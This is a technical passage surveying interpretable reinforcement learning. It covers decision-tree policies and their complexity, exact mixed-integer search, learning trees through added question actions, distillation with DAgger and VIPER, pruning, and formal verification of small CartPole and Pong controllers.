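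The optimal return from the start is the circuit's output, and computing that output is P-complete. P-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, but researchers believe that splitting the work among many processors can't speed them up dramatically. Under a similar assumption, Feng and Zhong prove that a neural network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent the policy but not the optimal return. People can still find the return by following the policy for n steps.

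*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) describes an even simpler example. In effect, there are n lights, each action flips two of them, and the agent earns 1 at every step where all the lights are off. Flipping two lights never changes whether the number of lit lights is odd or even, so the agent can turn them all off only if that number is even at the start. The optimal return therefore depends on whether the number is odd or even, which a circuit with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates can't compute. The proof needs no unproven assumption.

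The policy, which Zhu and colleagues don't analyse, is short. It turns off any two lights that are on, and once all are off, it flips the same light twice so that nothing changes. A person can also tell an odd number of lights from an even one by counting. So a function that is provably hard for shallow circuits can be easy for people, and results about circuits don't necessarily carry over to readability.

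Values tend to be more complicated than policies because anyone who knows the optimal return of each action can find the best action by picking the one with the highest return. Feng and Zhong use this to prove that, when the number of actions is polynomial, the optimal values are at least as complex as an optimal policy, up to the computation needed to compare the returns.

Either the rules of a problem or its optimal policy can be the simpler of the two. If every reward is zero, for example, any policy is optimal, however complicated the transitions are. Similarly, Dong and colleagues note that a problem may contain variables that change in complicated ways but never affect the reward.

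Two experiments suggest that the rules are usually simplest, followed by the policy and then the values. Both used MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots, and measured how well small neural networks could imitate each function. Zhu and colleagues found larger errors for the values than for the transitions and rewards in all five tasks. Feng and Zhong also measured the policy in four tasks, and its error was always between those for the rules and the values. However, neither group had an optimal policy to imitate, so they used the output of a training algorithm. A network's error in copying a function is also a poor guide to how easily a person could read that function.

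### Searching the rules as a policy

The following policy is optimal in every finite MDP, provided that a plan specifies what to do after each possible outcome: "Use the rules to find the plan with the highest expected return, and take its first action." The policy is only a sentence longer than the rules, so it is short whenever they are, and every interpretable MDP would seem to have an interpretable solution.

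This is consistent with the theorem about factored MDPs. Allender and colleagues count the gates needed to compute the policy's actions, and searching for the best plan takes a huge number of gates, even though a short sentence can describe the search.

Dong and colleagues show how this trade-off works in the binary-digit problem. Suppose the agent looks k steps ahead and then uses a stored function to score the states it could reach. The stored function needs only 2ᴴ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ pieces, but a simple search has to try 2ᵏ sequences of actions. At H = 20, the numbers are:

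| Steps searched | Pieces in the stored function | Sequences to try |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,097,152 | 1 |
| 5 | 65,536 | 32 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 64 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 |

The product of the last two columns is the same in every row. Searching further ahead makes the policy shorter to write down, but each decision takes longer by the same factor. The digit rule avoids this trade-off because it uses a pattern in the rules, whereas the simple search tries every sequence.

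A partial search is sometimes enough. On the random problem with 765 pieces, Dong and colleagues got a nearly optimal return by adding a three-step search to a trained network. But the resulting policy still contains the network, so it is no easier to read.

Whether a policy is short to state and whether it is short to execute are therefore different questions:

| Policy | Length when written down | Work for one decision |
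|---|---|---|
| Tree of cut-offs for the binary-digit problem, H = 20 | 2,097,151 tests | 21 tests |
| Digit rule for the same problem | One line | 20 doublings |
| Search for the same problem | The rules and one sentence | About a million sequences |
| Search for 3-SAT with 100 variables | The rules and one sentence | Up to 10³⁰ combinations, if tried one by one |
| Lowest-numbered gate that can be filled in | One line | One pass through the list of gates |

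A policy passes Lipton's test of simulatability only if it is short and takes little work to carry out. The tree of cut-offs is too long, and the searches require too much work. Only the digit rule and the gate rule pass.

A policy that is short to state but long to execute is still somewhat useful to a reader. Someone who reads "search for the best plan" knows what the agent is trying to achieve and can object to the goal or point out a mistake in the rules, but can't predict the agent's actions.

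People can sometimes check a decision without repeating the search that led to it. In the 3-SAT problem, an agent that decides to try can show the values it plans to set, and a person can check them against 100 clauses in a few minutes. If the agent gives up, a person may have no similarly quick way to check that decision. Most complexity theorists believe that some formulas without a solution have no short proof that no solution exists.

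## Small grid worlds, where a good tree exists but learning can miss it

Some problems have no short policy that does well, but many small grid worlds have a near-optimal decision tree with only a few tests. Whether an algorithm finds that tree depends largely on whether it is given the transition probabilities and rewards. If it is, it can search for the best tree and sometimes prove that no better one exists. If it has to learn by trial and error, it can miss a tree with a single test, even in a grid of four cells.

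### Searching for the best tree when the rules are known

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, by Vos and Verwer, turns the search for the best tree of a given depth into a mixed-integer program. Such a program maximises a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities, and some of its unknowns must be whole numbers. General-purpose software exists for solving these programs.

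The unknowns that describe the agent's behaviour are state-action frequencies. The frequency x(s, a) is the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted in the same way as rewards. The return is then the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions. The frequencies must also satisfy

Σ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

for every state s, where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The left side adds up the actions taken in s, and the right side adds up the ways of getting there.

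In the four-cell grid, suppose the agent is equally likely to start in each cell, γ is 0.9, and the policy is "if x ≤ 1 go right, otherwise go down". The agent can be in a left-hand cell only on the first step, so each of those two cells has a frequency of 0.25. The top-right cell's frequency is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475. The goal cell's frequency g satisfies g = 0.25 + 0.9 × (0.25 + 0.475) + 0.9g, so g = 9.025. Only actions in the goal cell earn a reward, so the return is 9.025, which is also the average of the four cells' values (10, 9, 9 and 8.1).

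With these constraints alone, the best frequencies describe an optimal policy that may be as complicated as it likes. Vos and Verwer therefore add yes-or-no unknowns that select one test for each node of the tree and one action for each leaf. Further constraints follow every state down the tree to its leaf. If the leaf's action for state s is not a, the constraint

x(s, a) ≤ π(s, a) / (1 − γ)

sets the frequency to zero, because π(s, a) is then 0. If the leaf's action is a, π(s, a) is 1 and the constraint has no effect, since all the frequencies together add up to only 1/(1 − γ), or 10 in the grid.

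Trying every tree would take too long. Frozen Lake is a standard test problem in which an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. A 4 × 4 lake has six possible tests and four actions, so the number of full trees of depth 3, each with 7 tests and 8 leaves, is 6⁷ × 4⁸, or about 18 billion.

The solver uses branch and bound instead. It first allows fractional choices, such as half of one test and half of another, which makes the program easy to solve and gives an upper limit on the return of any real tree. It then fixes some choices, recalculates the limit, and discards every group of trees whose limit is below the return of the best tree found so far. Vos and Verwer count that tree as optimal once the remaining limit is within 0.01% of its return. The solver took two seconds to reach this point on the 4 × 4 lake.

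### What seven tests can achieve

Vos and Verwer applied the method to 13 problems with trees of depth 3. They scaled the returns so that acting at random scores 0 and the unrestricted optimum scores 1. After two hours, the tree was close to the optimum in 8 of the 13 problems, and the solver had proved in 7 of them that no better tree of that depth exists. Some of the results were:

| Problem | States | Score of the tree | Time to prove it optimal |
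|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.96 | 2 seconds |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | 64 | 0.95 | 98 seconds |
| Robot in a 5 × 5 × 5 grid | 125 | 1.00 | 5 minutes |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 7 minutes |
| Stock control | 101 | 1.00 | 42 minutes |
| Frozen Lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.68 | No proof in 2 hours |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | 0.52 | No proof in 2 hours |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 2,424 | 0.43 | No proof in 2 hours |

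Where a tree has been proved the best of its depth, we know how much performance is lost by keeping the tree that small. On the 4 × 4 lake, the loss is 4% of the difference between acting at random and acting optimally. In the three-dimensional grid it is zero to two decimal places, and a tree of 7 tests does as well as one of 68 tests that another program built to reproduce an optimal policy exactly. The stock control result is more surprising, because the shop can choose among 100 order quantities and a tree with 8 leaves can use at most 8 of them.

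The low scores at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret because the solver ran out of time. In tic-tac-toe, distillation found a tree of the same depth that scored 0.80, so the solver's 0.43 reflects the unfinished search more than the limits of small trees. A tree of that depth would probably still score below the best policy, because its 8 leaves can choose at most eight of the nine squares.

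### Why the search is hard

Finding a good tree involves choosing the tests and an action for each leaf. Choosing the actions can be NP-hard even when the tests are fixed. This follows from a result that Petrik and Luss prove in *Interpretable Policies for Dynamic Product Recommendations* for policies that must take the same action in every state of a given group. Each leaf of a tree with fixed tests defines such a group.

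Their groups are the product pages of a travel website. A state combines the customer's type and the product on display. The site doesn't know the customer's type, so it has to make the same recommendation to everyone on a page. It can't choose the best recommendation for each page separately, because recommendations on one page affect which types of customer arrive at the others.

The difficulty grows with the number of groups. For a tree with 8 leaves and 4 actions, a computer can try all 65,536 ways of assigning actions to leaves. For a website with 25 products and one recommendation per page, there are about 10³⁵ possibilities, so Petrik and Luss also use mixed-integer programming.

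The method was tested on simulated customers based on data from a sailboat rental company. The value of recommendations is the increase in the share of customers who buy something. On average, the restricted policy achieved more than half of the increase possible for a site that knew every customer's type.

In one of the ten cases listed, however, a simple method that ignored the effect of recommendations on other pages achieved 67% of the possible increase, compared with 57% for the mixed-integer program after 50 minutes. The program could have chosen the same recommendations, since they depended only on the page, so the solver had probably not found the best policy.

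### Searching in rounds

The mixed-integer program for tic-tac-toe has about 61,000 unknowns and 218,000 constraints. Much of the difficulty is that changing the action in one state changes how often the agent visits others. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) breaks this link by searching in rounds.

In each round, the algorithm calculates the return of the current tree from every state. It then scores each action in each state by adding the expected immediate reward to the discounted return of following the current tree afterwards, and finds the tree whose actions have the highest total score. Because the scores stay fixed during the round, the states no longer affect each other, and several processors can share the work.

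For example, suppose the current tree for the four-cell grid is "always go right", with γ = 0.9. Its return is 10 from the goal, 9 from the bottom-left cell and 0 from both top cells, where the agent ends up pushing against the wall. The scores for the two useful actions are:

| Cell | Go right | Go down |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 8.1 |
| Top right | 0 | 9 |
| Bottom left | 9 | 8.1 |
| Goal | 10 | 10 |

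A tree that goes right in the bottom row and down in the top row scores 36.1 in total. The best tree that tests x scores 35.2. The round therefore produces "if y ≤ 1 go right, otherwise go down", which is one of the grid's optimal policies.

Each round finds the best tree for its own scores, but that tree may not have the highest return. Xiong and colleagues prove that the rounds reach the optimum if the permitted trees can represent an optimal policy and each improved policy along the way. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover problems where limiting the policy to a small tree lowers the return.

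With trees of depth 3 and an hour per problem, the method beat the single large program on five of nine test problems and did worse on the other four. The largest problem had 7,958 states. Starting from a tree that the large program had found in five minutes sometimes helped a lot. On one problem with 4,093 states, the method scored 0.64 with this start, while the large program scored 0.05 after an hour. Some of the reported gains are small in absolute terms. A 506% improvement on another problem was an increase from 0.0005 to 0.003, which is still barely better than acting at random.

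One of the resulting trees controls a tiger chasing an antelope around a 5 × 5 grid, and covers 625 states with 8 leaves. When the antelope is in the open, the tiger moves up if it is in the lower part of the grid and down otherwise. Xiong and colleagues describe this as moving towards the prey, but the test uses only the tiger's row. As long as the antelope stays in the open, the tiger moves back and forth between two neighbouring rows. A reader can notice this because the tree is short. A test that compared the two animals' rows might give a better policy, but the vocabulary did not include one.

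### Learning a tree by asking questions

All of these searches need the full transition probabilities. Often there is only a simulator, or a real environment, and the agent has to learn from experience. Topin and colleagues proposed iterative bounding MDPs for this situation. They wrap the original problem in a larger one, in which the agent may ask questions about its state before it acts. In the four-cell grid, an episode might go as follows:

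1. The agent is in the top-left cell, but knows only that x and y are both between 0 and 2.
2. It asks whether x ≤ 1. The answer is yes, so it now knows that x is between 0 and 1. It stays in the same cell and receives a fixed reward, ζ, for asking.
3. It moves right and receives the grid's usual reward for that move. Its knowledge then resets to the full ranges.
4. It asks again whether x ≤ 1, and this time the answer is no.
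5. It moves down and reaches the goal.

If the agent chooses its actions using only the ranges known so far, its policy is a decision tree. To draw the tree, we start with the full ranges and look up the agent's action. If the action is a question, it becomes the first test. For each of the two answers, we narrow the ranges and look up the next action, and we repeat this until the action is a move in the grid, which becomes a leaf. The policy above gives one test and two leaves. A policy that never stops asking questions gives an infinite tree.

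The value of ζ controls the size of the tree. Topin and colleagues use a small negative value, which penalizes the agent for each test, so an extra test is worthwhile only if it improves the agent's moves enough to offset the penalty. Any standard learning method can train the policy, including one that uses a neural network. The tree reproduces the network's decisions exactly, so the network isn't part of the final policy.

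### Acting on partial information without memory

A policy for the larger problem must meet three conditions to be an ordinary decision tree. It can't use the agent's true position directly, because the agent would then have no reason to ask questions. It can't choose actions at random, because the same answers could then lead to different subtrees. It also can't remember what happened before the last question or move.

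Kohler and colleagues point out that these conditions turn tree learning into a known problem. The larger problem becomes a partially observable MDP, in which the known ranges are visible and the true position is hidden. A tree is a deterministic, memoryless policy that acts on the current known ranges.

An agent with memory can reach the goal from every cell by going right once and then always going down, without testing x or y. But this policy depends on whether the agent has already made its first move, so it isn't a tree over x and y.

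Kohler and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Littman that finding the best deterministic policy without memory is NP-hard, even when all the rules are known. Petrik and Luss base their hardness proof on the same result, because both problems require choosing one action for a whole group of states. In the four-cell grid with two possible questions, the agent can be in 9 states of knowledge and has 6 actions, which gives about 10 million policies, compared with 256 in the original grid.

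A computer could check 10 million policies one by one, so the number of policies doesn't fully explain why learning fails in this grid. Another reason is that the meaning of an observation depends on the policy. When the agent knows nothing, it could be in any cell, but the probability of each cell depends on the policy it follows. Based on the frequencies calculated earlier, the agent spends about 90% of its discounted time in the goal cell if it follows the optimal tree, but about 48% if it always goes right.

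This is a problem for Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimated returns, one for each action in each observed situation. After every step, it adjusts an estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. In an ordinary MDP, the situation is the full state, and the best return from it is a fixed number. In the grid with questions, the return from moving right without asking depends on where the agent usually is when it knows nothing. Improving one part of the policy can therefore make the estimates for other parts wrong.

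### Why a simple tree is not an obvious target

The returns show a further difficulty. In one of the tests by Kohler and colleagues, γ is 0.99 and asking a question earns ζ = 0.5. Starting from a random cell, with rewards for questions included, the returns are:

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin between right and down at every step | 98.3 |
| Test x, then move | 73.9 |
| Test x, and also y if x ≤ 1, then move | 73.7 |
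| Ask forever | 50.0 |
| Always go right | 49.8 |

The one-test tree is the best deterministic policy, but tossing a coin does much better because the agent never uses a step to run a test. A learning method that allows random policies will therefore tend to move away from the tree. The tree also isn't best from every starting cell, since always going down from the top-right cell earns 99, compared with 73.9 for the tree.

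Topin and colleagues penalize questions, but here questions are rewarded because each one takes a step, during which an agent in the goal cell misses a reward of 1. If questions were not rewarded, the one-test tree would have a return of only 48.8. Always going right would then be slightly better, even though it never reaches the goal from half of the cells.

### How often learning finds the one-test tree

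Kohler and colleagues tested six learning algorithms on this grid. Three were standard methods, namely Q-learning, the similar Sarsa, and policy gradient, which adjusts the probability of each action directly. The other three were "asymmetric" versions, which can use the agent's true position during training, but the finished policy can't.

The experiment used 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1, with 100 training runs per value, for a total of 10,000 runs for each of the six algorithms. The one-test tree is the best tree for almost all of these values, but none of the algorithms found it often. The most common result was a tree with no tests, which makes the same move everywhere. At ζ = 0.5, Q-learning produced such a tree in almost all of its 100 runs. The asymmetric versions of Q-learning and Sarsa found the one-test tree more often than the standard versions.

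A second experiment compared three tasks:

- the original grid
- the grid with questions, with the agent's position visible
- the grid with questions, with the agent's position hidden

For each task, Kohler and colleagues tried many combinations of learning rate, exploration and other settings, and ran each combination ten times for a million steps. Q-learning found the optimal policy in about 50% of runs when the agent could see its position, with or without questions. When the position was hidden, it found the one-test tree in only about 3% of runs.

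So hiding the agent's position made learning harder, but adding questions to the grid didn't. The comparison is slightly uneven, because an agent that can see its position only has to learn to ignore the questions, while one that can't has to learn when to use them.

### When the next state does not depend on the action

Learning works much better if the agent's actions don't affect what comes next. Kohler and colleagues show this with a classification task, in which the agent labels each of four points as green or red. After each label, the next point is chosen at random from the same four. As in the grid, the agent can't see a point's coordinates and has to ask about them. A tree with one test labels every point correctly.

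They trained the three standard algorithms with 200 values of ζ between 0 and 1, and this time the algorithms consistently found the best tree. If two points lie within the known range, each is now equally likely to be the current one, whatever the agent did earlier. If one is green and one is red, either label is correct half the time. The known ranges therefore contain everything the agent needs to predict the outcome of its next action, and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP.

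This contrast supports the explanation based on hidden information, but neural networks can fail even on classification. In *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) tested two neural-network methods on seven small classification tasks, each with 16 points that a tree of depth 2 could label perfectly. Neither method consistently found the best tree, mainly because the networks only approximated the policy and the returns. The later experiments stored exact tables instead. Rewriting the task as an ordinary MDP made it possible to guarantee finding the best tree.

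### How much the experiments establish

The 3% success rate is an average over all the settings, including bad ones. Q-learning's 50% rate on an ordinary four-cell grid suggests that many of the settings were unsuitable. With the best of 768 combinations, asymmetric Q-learning and asymmetric Sarsa each found the one-test tree in all ten runs. This shows that the algorithms can find the tree, but it may exaggerate how reliable they are. A combination that works half of the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so one such streak among 768 such combinations wouldn't be very surprising.

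A low success rate also matters less if each run takes little compute. If each independent run has a 3% chance of success, 100 runs have a 95% chance of producing the best tree at least once, and we can identify it by comparing returns. But 100 runs of a million steps each is far too much work for a four-cell grid, where a person can find the tree by looking. The experiments don't show how quickly the success rate falls in larger problems.

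Another limitation is that these experiments discount a question in the same way as a move. The original method by Topin and colleagues uses a separate discount factor for questions, which can be very close to 1. If that factor were exactly 1 and each question carried a penalty of 0.01, the one-test tree would have a return of 98.0 and always going right would have 49.8. That gap is much larger than in the experiments with ζ = 0.5, where the returns were 73.9 and 49.8. Learning might then be easier, although the position would still be hidden.

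A larger task, balancing a pole on a cart, provides some evidence against this hope. Kohler and colleagues used neural networks and no discounting for this task. With their best settings, the two methods they adapted from Topin and colleagues averaged 53 and 139 out of a possible 200. Individual runs found trees that scored 160 or more, but the most common trees were useless because they always pushed the cart the same way or repeated the same test forever. Learning trees this way was therefore unreliable there too, although this experiment can't separate the effect of hidden information from that of neural networks.

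### Fixing the shape and training by gradient

Another approach is to choose the tree's shape in advance and learn its tests and actions. Gradient methods, which train neural networks through small adjustments, don't work on an ordinary tree, because moving a cut-off slightly usually changes no actions, and when a state does cross the cut-off, its action changes abruptly.

Silva and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2020, which Vos and Verwer summarise. Each test becomes soft, so a state near the cut-off goes partly down each branch. A test can also mix several variables, and a leaf can mix several actions. This makes the return change smoothly, so gradient methods can improve the tree. After training, each test keeps one variable and a sharp cut-off, and each leaf keeps one action.

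Converting the soft tree to a hard one can ruin the policy. In the four-cell grid with γ = 0.99, a soft tree that chooses between right and down with equal probability has a return of 98.3, close to the optimal 99.0, so training has little left to improve. But a hard tree must choose one action, such as going right everywhere, and the return drops to 49.8. A slightly better soft tree might have become the optimal hard tree, but the returns during training do little to show which soft trees will still perform well after conversion.

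Vos and Verwer ran the method by Silva and colleagues on their own problems but left it out of their comparison because its trees did no better than random actions. They don't explain why, so the failure might come from the conversion, the training or the settings. Kohler and colleagues are more positive about gradient-trained trees in general and say these can perform well. They recommend that researchers work on these trees or on distillation instead of trying to overcome hidden information.

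SYMPOL, a method published by Marton and colleagues in 2025, aims to reduce the loss from conversion by optimising the tree directly. According to Kohler and colleagues, the SYMPOL paper found that this training often has to be stabilised, for example by changing the number of examples per update, before it can match distillation.

Choosing the tree's shape in advance also makes it harder to trade size against performance. If the shape is too small, no setting of its tests gives a good policy, and if it is too large, someone has to prune the tree afterwards. Vos and Verwer mention a method for self-driving cars in which the designers choose both the shape of the tree and the variable in each test. Training only adjusts the numbers, so the tree's readability depends on the designers, and learning can't find a simpler tree.

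## Balancing a pole with a small tree, and proving that it works

Learning a tree by trial and error is unreliable even in a four-cell grid, so researchers usually train a neural network first and then fit a tree to its actions. The standard test problem is CartPole, in which a pole is hinged to a cart and the agent pushes the cart left or right 50 times a second. The four state variables are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step until the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track. Episodes last at most 200 or 500 steps, depending on the version.

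A tree with two tests can balance the pole for a whole 200-step episode. Such a policy is easy to read, but showing that it never drops the pole is much harder.

### Copying a network's actions

The simplest form of distillation is behaviour cloning. The network, called the teacher, plays many episodes, and a program records each state and the action the teacher takes there. A standard classification-tree algorithm, such as CART, then builds a tree, called the student, that predicts the teacher's action from the state.

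CART chooses tests that sort the recorded actions well, and all the records come from states the teacher visited. A good teacher keeps the pole nearly upright, so a small student's few tests distinguish between states within a narrow band of angles. But a small student can't copy the teacher perfectly, and it may soon let the pole lean further than the teacher ever did. It then has no useful tests for the states it is in, and some of its tests separate states it never reaches.

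An algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") lets the student determine which states the data cover. After a first round with the teacher's own episodes, each round has four steps:

1. Run the latest student and record the states it visits.
2. Look up the teacher's action in each of these states.
3. Add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Fit a new tree to all the data.

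DAgger still treats every wrong action as equally bad. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses a corridor to show why this can be misleading. In one version, positions run from −9 to 9, and the agent starts at 0. A side exit at −8 earns 30, the right end earns 29.5, and the left end earns nothing. The teacher walks left and takes the exit. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher in nine of the ten positions it visits but misses the exit and earns nothing. A student that always goes right agrees in only one of ten positions and earns 29.5.

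Their own algorithm, VIPER, modifies DAgger to give each state s the weight

V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the teacher's return from s, and Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a first and following the teacher afterwards. Before fitting each tree, VIPER resamples the data in proportion to these weights. Suppose 150 steps remain in a CartPole episode. If the pole is upright and still, either push is fine, and the weight is about 0. If the pole is about to fall, the right push might save all 150 steps and the wrong one only 3, so the weight is 147. If the pole is already beyond saving, both pushes earn about the same, and the weight is again close to 0. This keeps the tree from wasting tests on hopeless states that earlier students left in the data.

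The weight is the return lost by taking the worst action. With two actions, that is the only mistake the student can make, but with more, the student may make a different one. In the corridor, for example, trying to leave where there is no exit ends the episode with nothing. The worst move therefore lowers the return by 30 at almost every position, so almost all positions get about the same weight.

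The weights can still make a big difference. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network for the Atari game Pong, using the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as state variables. For a perfect score of 21, VIPER needed a tree with 384 tests and DAgger one with 3,983. For a score of 20, they needed 63 and 1,729 tests. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* compares VIPER's trees with provably optimal ones and shows that VIPER's aren't always the best for their size.

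A teacher can also make a student's task needlessly hard. In the four-cell grid, an optimal teacher may go left once it is in the goal cell. A one-test tree that copies this may go left in the top-right cell too and never reach the goal from the top row. Kohler and colleagues found that DAgger and VIPER produced an optimal one-test tree more often when the teacher broke ties at random than when it always preferred the same action. Both kinds of teacher were optimal, so comparing their scores would not have shown which was easier to copy.

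### Reading a tree with two tests

In supplementary experiments, Kohler and colleagues distilled CartPole networks into trees of depth 2 or less. A typical result had a single test, "if ω ≤ 0.01 push left, otherwise push right", and balanced the pole for 185 of 200 steps on average. The best tree from VIPER averaged the full 200:

If ω ≤ 0.539 and θ ≤ 0, push left. Otherwise, push right.

Angles are in radians, and positive values mean the pole leans or turns right. The tree pushes the cart towards the side the pole leans to, except that it pushes right if the pole leans left but is swinging quickly right.

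A reader may find it odd that the tree has no matching exception for a pole that swings quickly to the left, and that it never uses the cart's position or velocity, so none of its tests keep the cart on the track. The perfect score shows that neither omission mattered in the 200-step test episodes. To find out whether the cart would eventually run off the track, the reader has to combine the tree with the cart's equations of motion.

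### Pruning a tree that grew too large

One way to get a small tree is to limit its depth in advance. Another is to let the tree grow and then prune it, as Ringer and Tokic (2026) do in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*. They allow distilled trees up to 1,024 leaves. Even in CartPole, the tree grows far larger than necessary before pruning.

Of the pruning methods tested, the one that did best in most tasks counts how often the policy uses each node and removes the least-used nodes in batches. After each batch, it runs the pruned policy to measure its reward. If the reward has dropped too far, the method puts the nodes back and tries removing each half of the batch separately. It also merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which simplifies the tree without changing any decision.

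The minimum acceptable reward can fall gradually. Suppose the original tree earns 500, each round of pruning may lower the reward by at most 25, and the reward may never fall below 400. The first pruned tree must earn at least 475. If it earns exactly that, the next must earn at least 450, and so on down to 400. The user therefore has to decide in advance how much total loss is acceptable.

In CartPole, the last pruning step cut the tree from eight leaves to six without reducing its performance. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the picture is less clear:

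| Leaves | Average reward | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning sometimes removes branches that were overfitted to the training data. But the spread is large compared with the differences between the averages, so chance may explain part of the recovery.

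Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely used nodes are essential, so they measure the reward after each cut. This check catches only failures that occur during the test episodes. A node that keeps the pole from falling in only one starting state in ten million would look useless, and the method would probably remove it.

### Turning the policy into a question for a solver

The leaves of a decision tree divide the state space into boxes with one action each. Once we know the action, the equations of motion give the next state. When the pole is nearly upright, CartPole's equations are approximately

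next θ = θ + 0.02ω

next ω = ω + 0.32θ − 0.29u

where u is 1 for a push to the right and −1 for a push to the left. The cart's position and velocity don't affect the pole in these equations, so two variables are enough to follow it.

Suppose that θ and ω can each start anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05, and that the agent uses the two-test tree. Since ω is below 0.539, only the test on θ matters, and it cuts the starting box in half:

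| Starting angle | Action | θ after one step | ω after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 to 0 | Left | −0.051 to 0.001 | 0.224 to 0.34 |
| Above 0, up to 0.05 | Right | −0.001 to 0.051 | −0.34 to −0.224 |

Both new boxes extend across θ = 0, so the tree splits each again, which makes four pieces. If we continue for 200 steps and no piece reaches 12 degrees (about 0.21 radians), the pole can't fall within 200 steps from any state in the starting box. Test runs can't prove this, because there are infinitely many starting states.

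We can also write the whole question as one formula instead of following boxes. The formula combines three conditions: the pole starts in the given box, every step follows the tree and the equations, and the pole leans too far at some step. We then give the formula to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. If no values do, the policy is safe for the number of steps the formula covers. If the solver finds some, they describe a counterexample, an episode in which the policy fails.

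The formula contains a copy of the policy for every step, so it gets long. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) explains that working through the episode in short stretches is often easier, but errors can build up. The table shows where such errors come from. In its first row, θ reaches 0.001 only if the pole started with θ = 0 and ω = 0.05, and in that case the new ω is 0.34. The new box therefore includes an impossible combination, θ = 0.001 and ω = 0.224. Boxes that are too large can cause false alarms, but they can't make the check miss a real failure.

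### Ten steps of CartPole and unlimited toy Pong

Bastani and colleagues trained a network to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole up, then used VIPER to extract a tree. A tree with one test kept the pole up for the full 200 steps. The SMT solver Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up from every start in which all four variables are within 0.05 of zero.

The proof covers only the first ten steps, or a fifth of a second at CartPole's usual speed, and it uses linear equations like the ones above instead of the exact ones. Keeping the pole up for ten steps is easy, since in the standard version it stays up for about nine even if the agent always pushes the same way.

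Bastani and colleagues proved much more about a toy version of Pong. A ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, with a paddle at the bottom and a wall in place of the opponent. The agent loses if the ball gets past the paddle. They trained a network of 600 neurons and extracted a tree with 15 tests from it. Both played perfectly in trials.

The aim was to prove that the tree never loses. It is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed time. The ball moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, so 40 steps are enough for it to go down and up again. Once it is back, the same argument applies to the next 40 steps, and so on forever.

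Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen, and the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined this case by hand and found a region where the tree took a clearly bad action, so they added a test at the top of the tree to choose a safer one. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also solved the problem. After each repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses, and every check took less than five seconds. The original network didn't fail in this case, but they couldn't tell whether it failed in others.

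They also asked whether a CartPole tree brings the pole back to upright and keeps it there, a property called stability. Their network and the tree distilled from it both scored a perfect 200, but neither was stable, because the reward requires only that the pole doesn't fall. They therefore distilled a new tree from a teacher based on linear-quadratic control, with a linear formula at each leaf. Near the upright position, this tree is a linear policy. Using a polynomial approximation of the equations of motion, a solver took 3.9 seconds to prove that the pole returns to upright from every start within 0.03 of zero.

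### Failures that testing is unlikely to find

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) extended the CartPole proofs by following boxes through the exact equations, using interval arithmetic to make sure that each box was large enough. The program drops any box that lies inside another box with the same action. If every box split in two at each step and none were dropped, there would be more than 10⁶⁰ boxes after 200 steps.

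König and colleagues checked six policies that scored close to the maximum of 500, three distilled with VIPER and three trained directly with gradients. They proved all six safe for ten steps but none for 200, and one only up to step 27. Because boxes can cause false alarms, they also looked for actual failures within 200 steps, and found them for two of the VIPER trees. One of these trees has a depth of 3, so it contains at most seven tests, and a person could read it in under a minute.

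The other tree that failed, which has a depth of 10, dropped the pole or left the track from only 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starts. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 episodes has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of including a failure. A failure rate of about one in eight million may be acceptable for a toy but not for a machine that starts up millions of times near people.

Counterexamples can also help with training. König and colleagues traced each possible failure back ten steps, started half of the new training episodes from those earlier states, and rechecked the retrained tree. Over 48 runs, the average number of provably safe steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same procedure without these starting states reached at least 85.2, so much of the gain came from additional training and from keeping the trees that were provably safe for the most steps.

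The longer proofs came with a lower score. The average return fell from 496 to 423 with the counterexamples, and to 477 without them. König and colleagues suggest the scores fell because the new training episodes stopped at step 200, whereas the score covers 500 steps. No run produced a tree that was provably safe for all 200 steps. In 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples, the checking program ran out of memory.

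The method worked much better on a version of MountainCar, the task of driving out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, it produced a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start, compared with 46 of 60 without the counterexamples. Average returns also rose, from 84 to 92.

### What happens between two decisions

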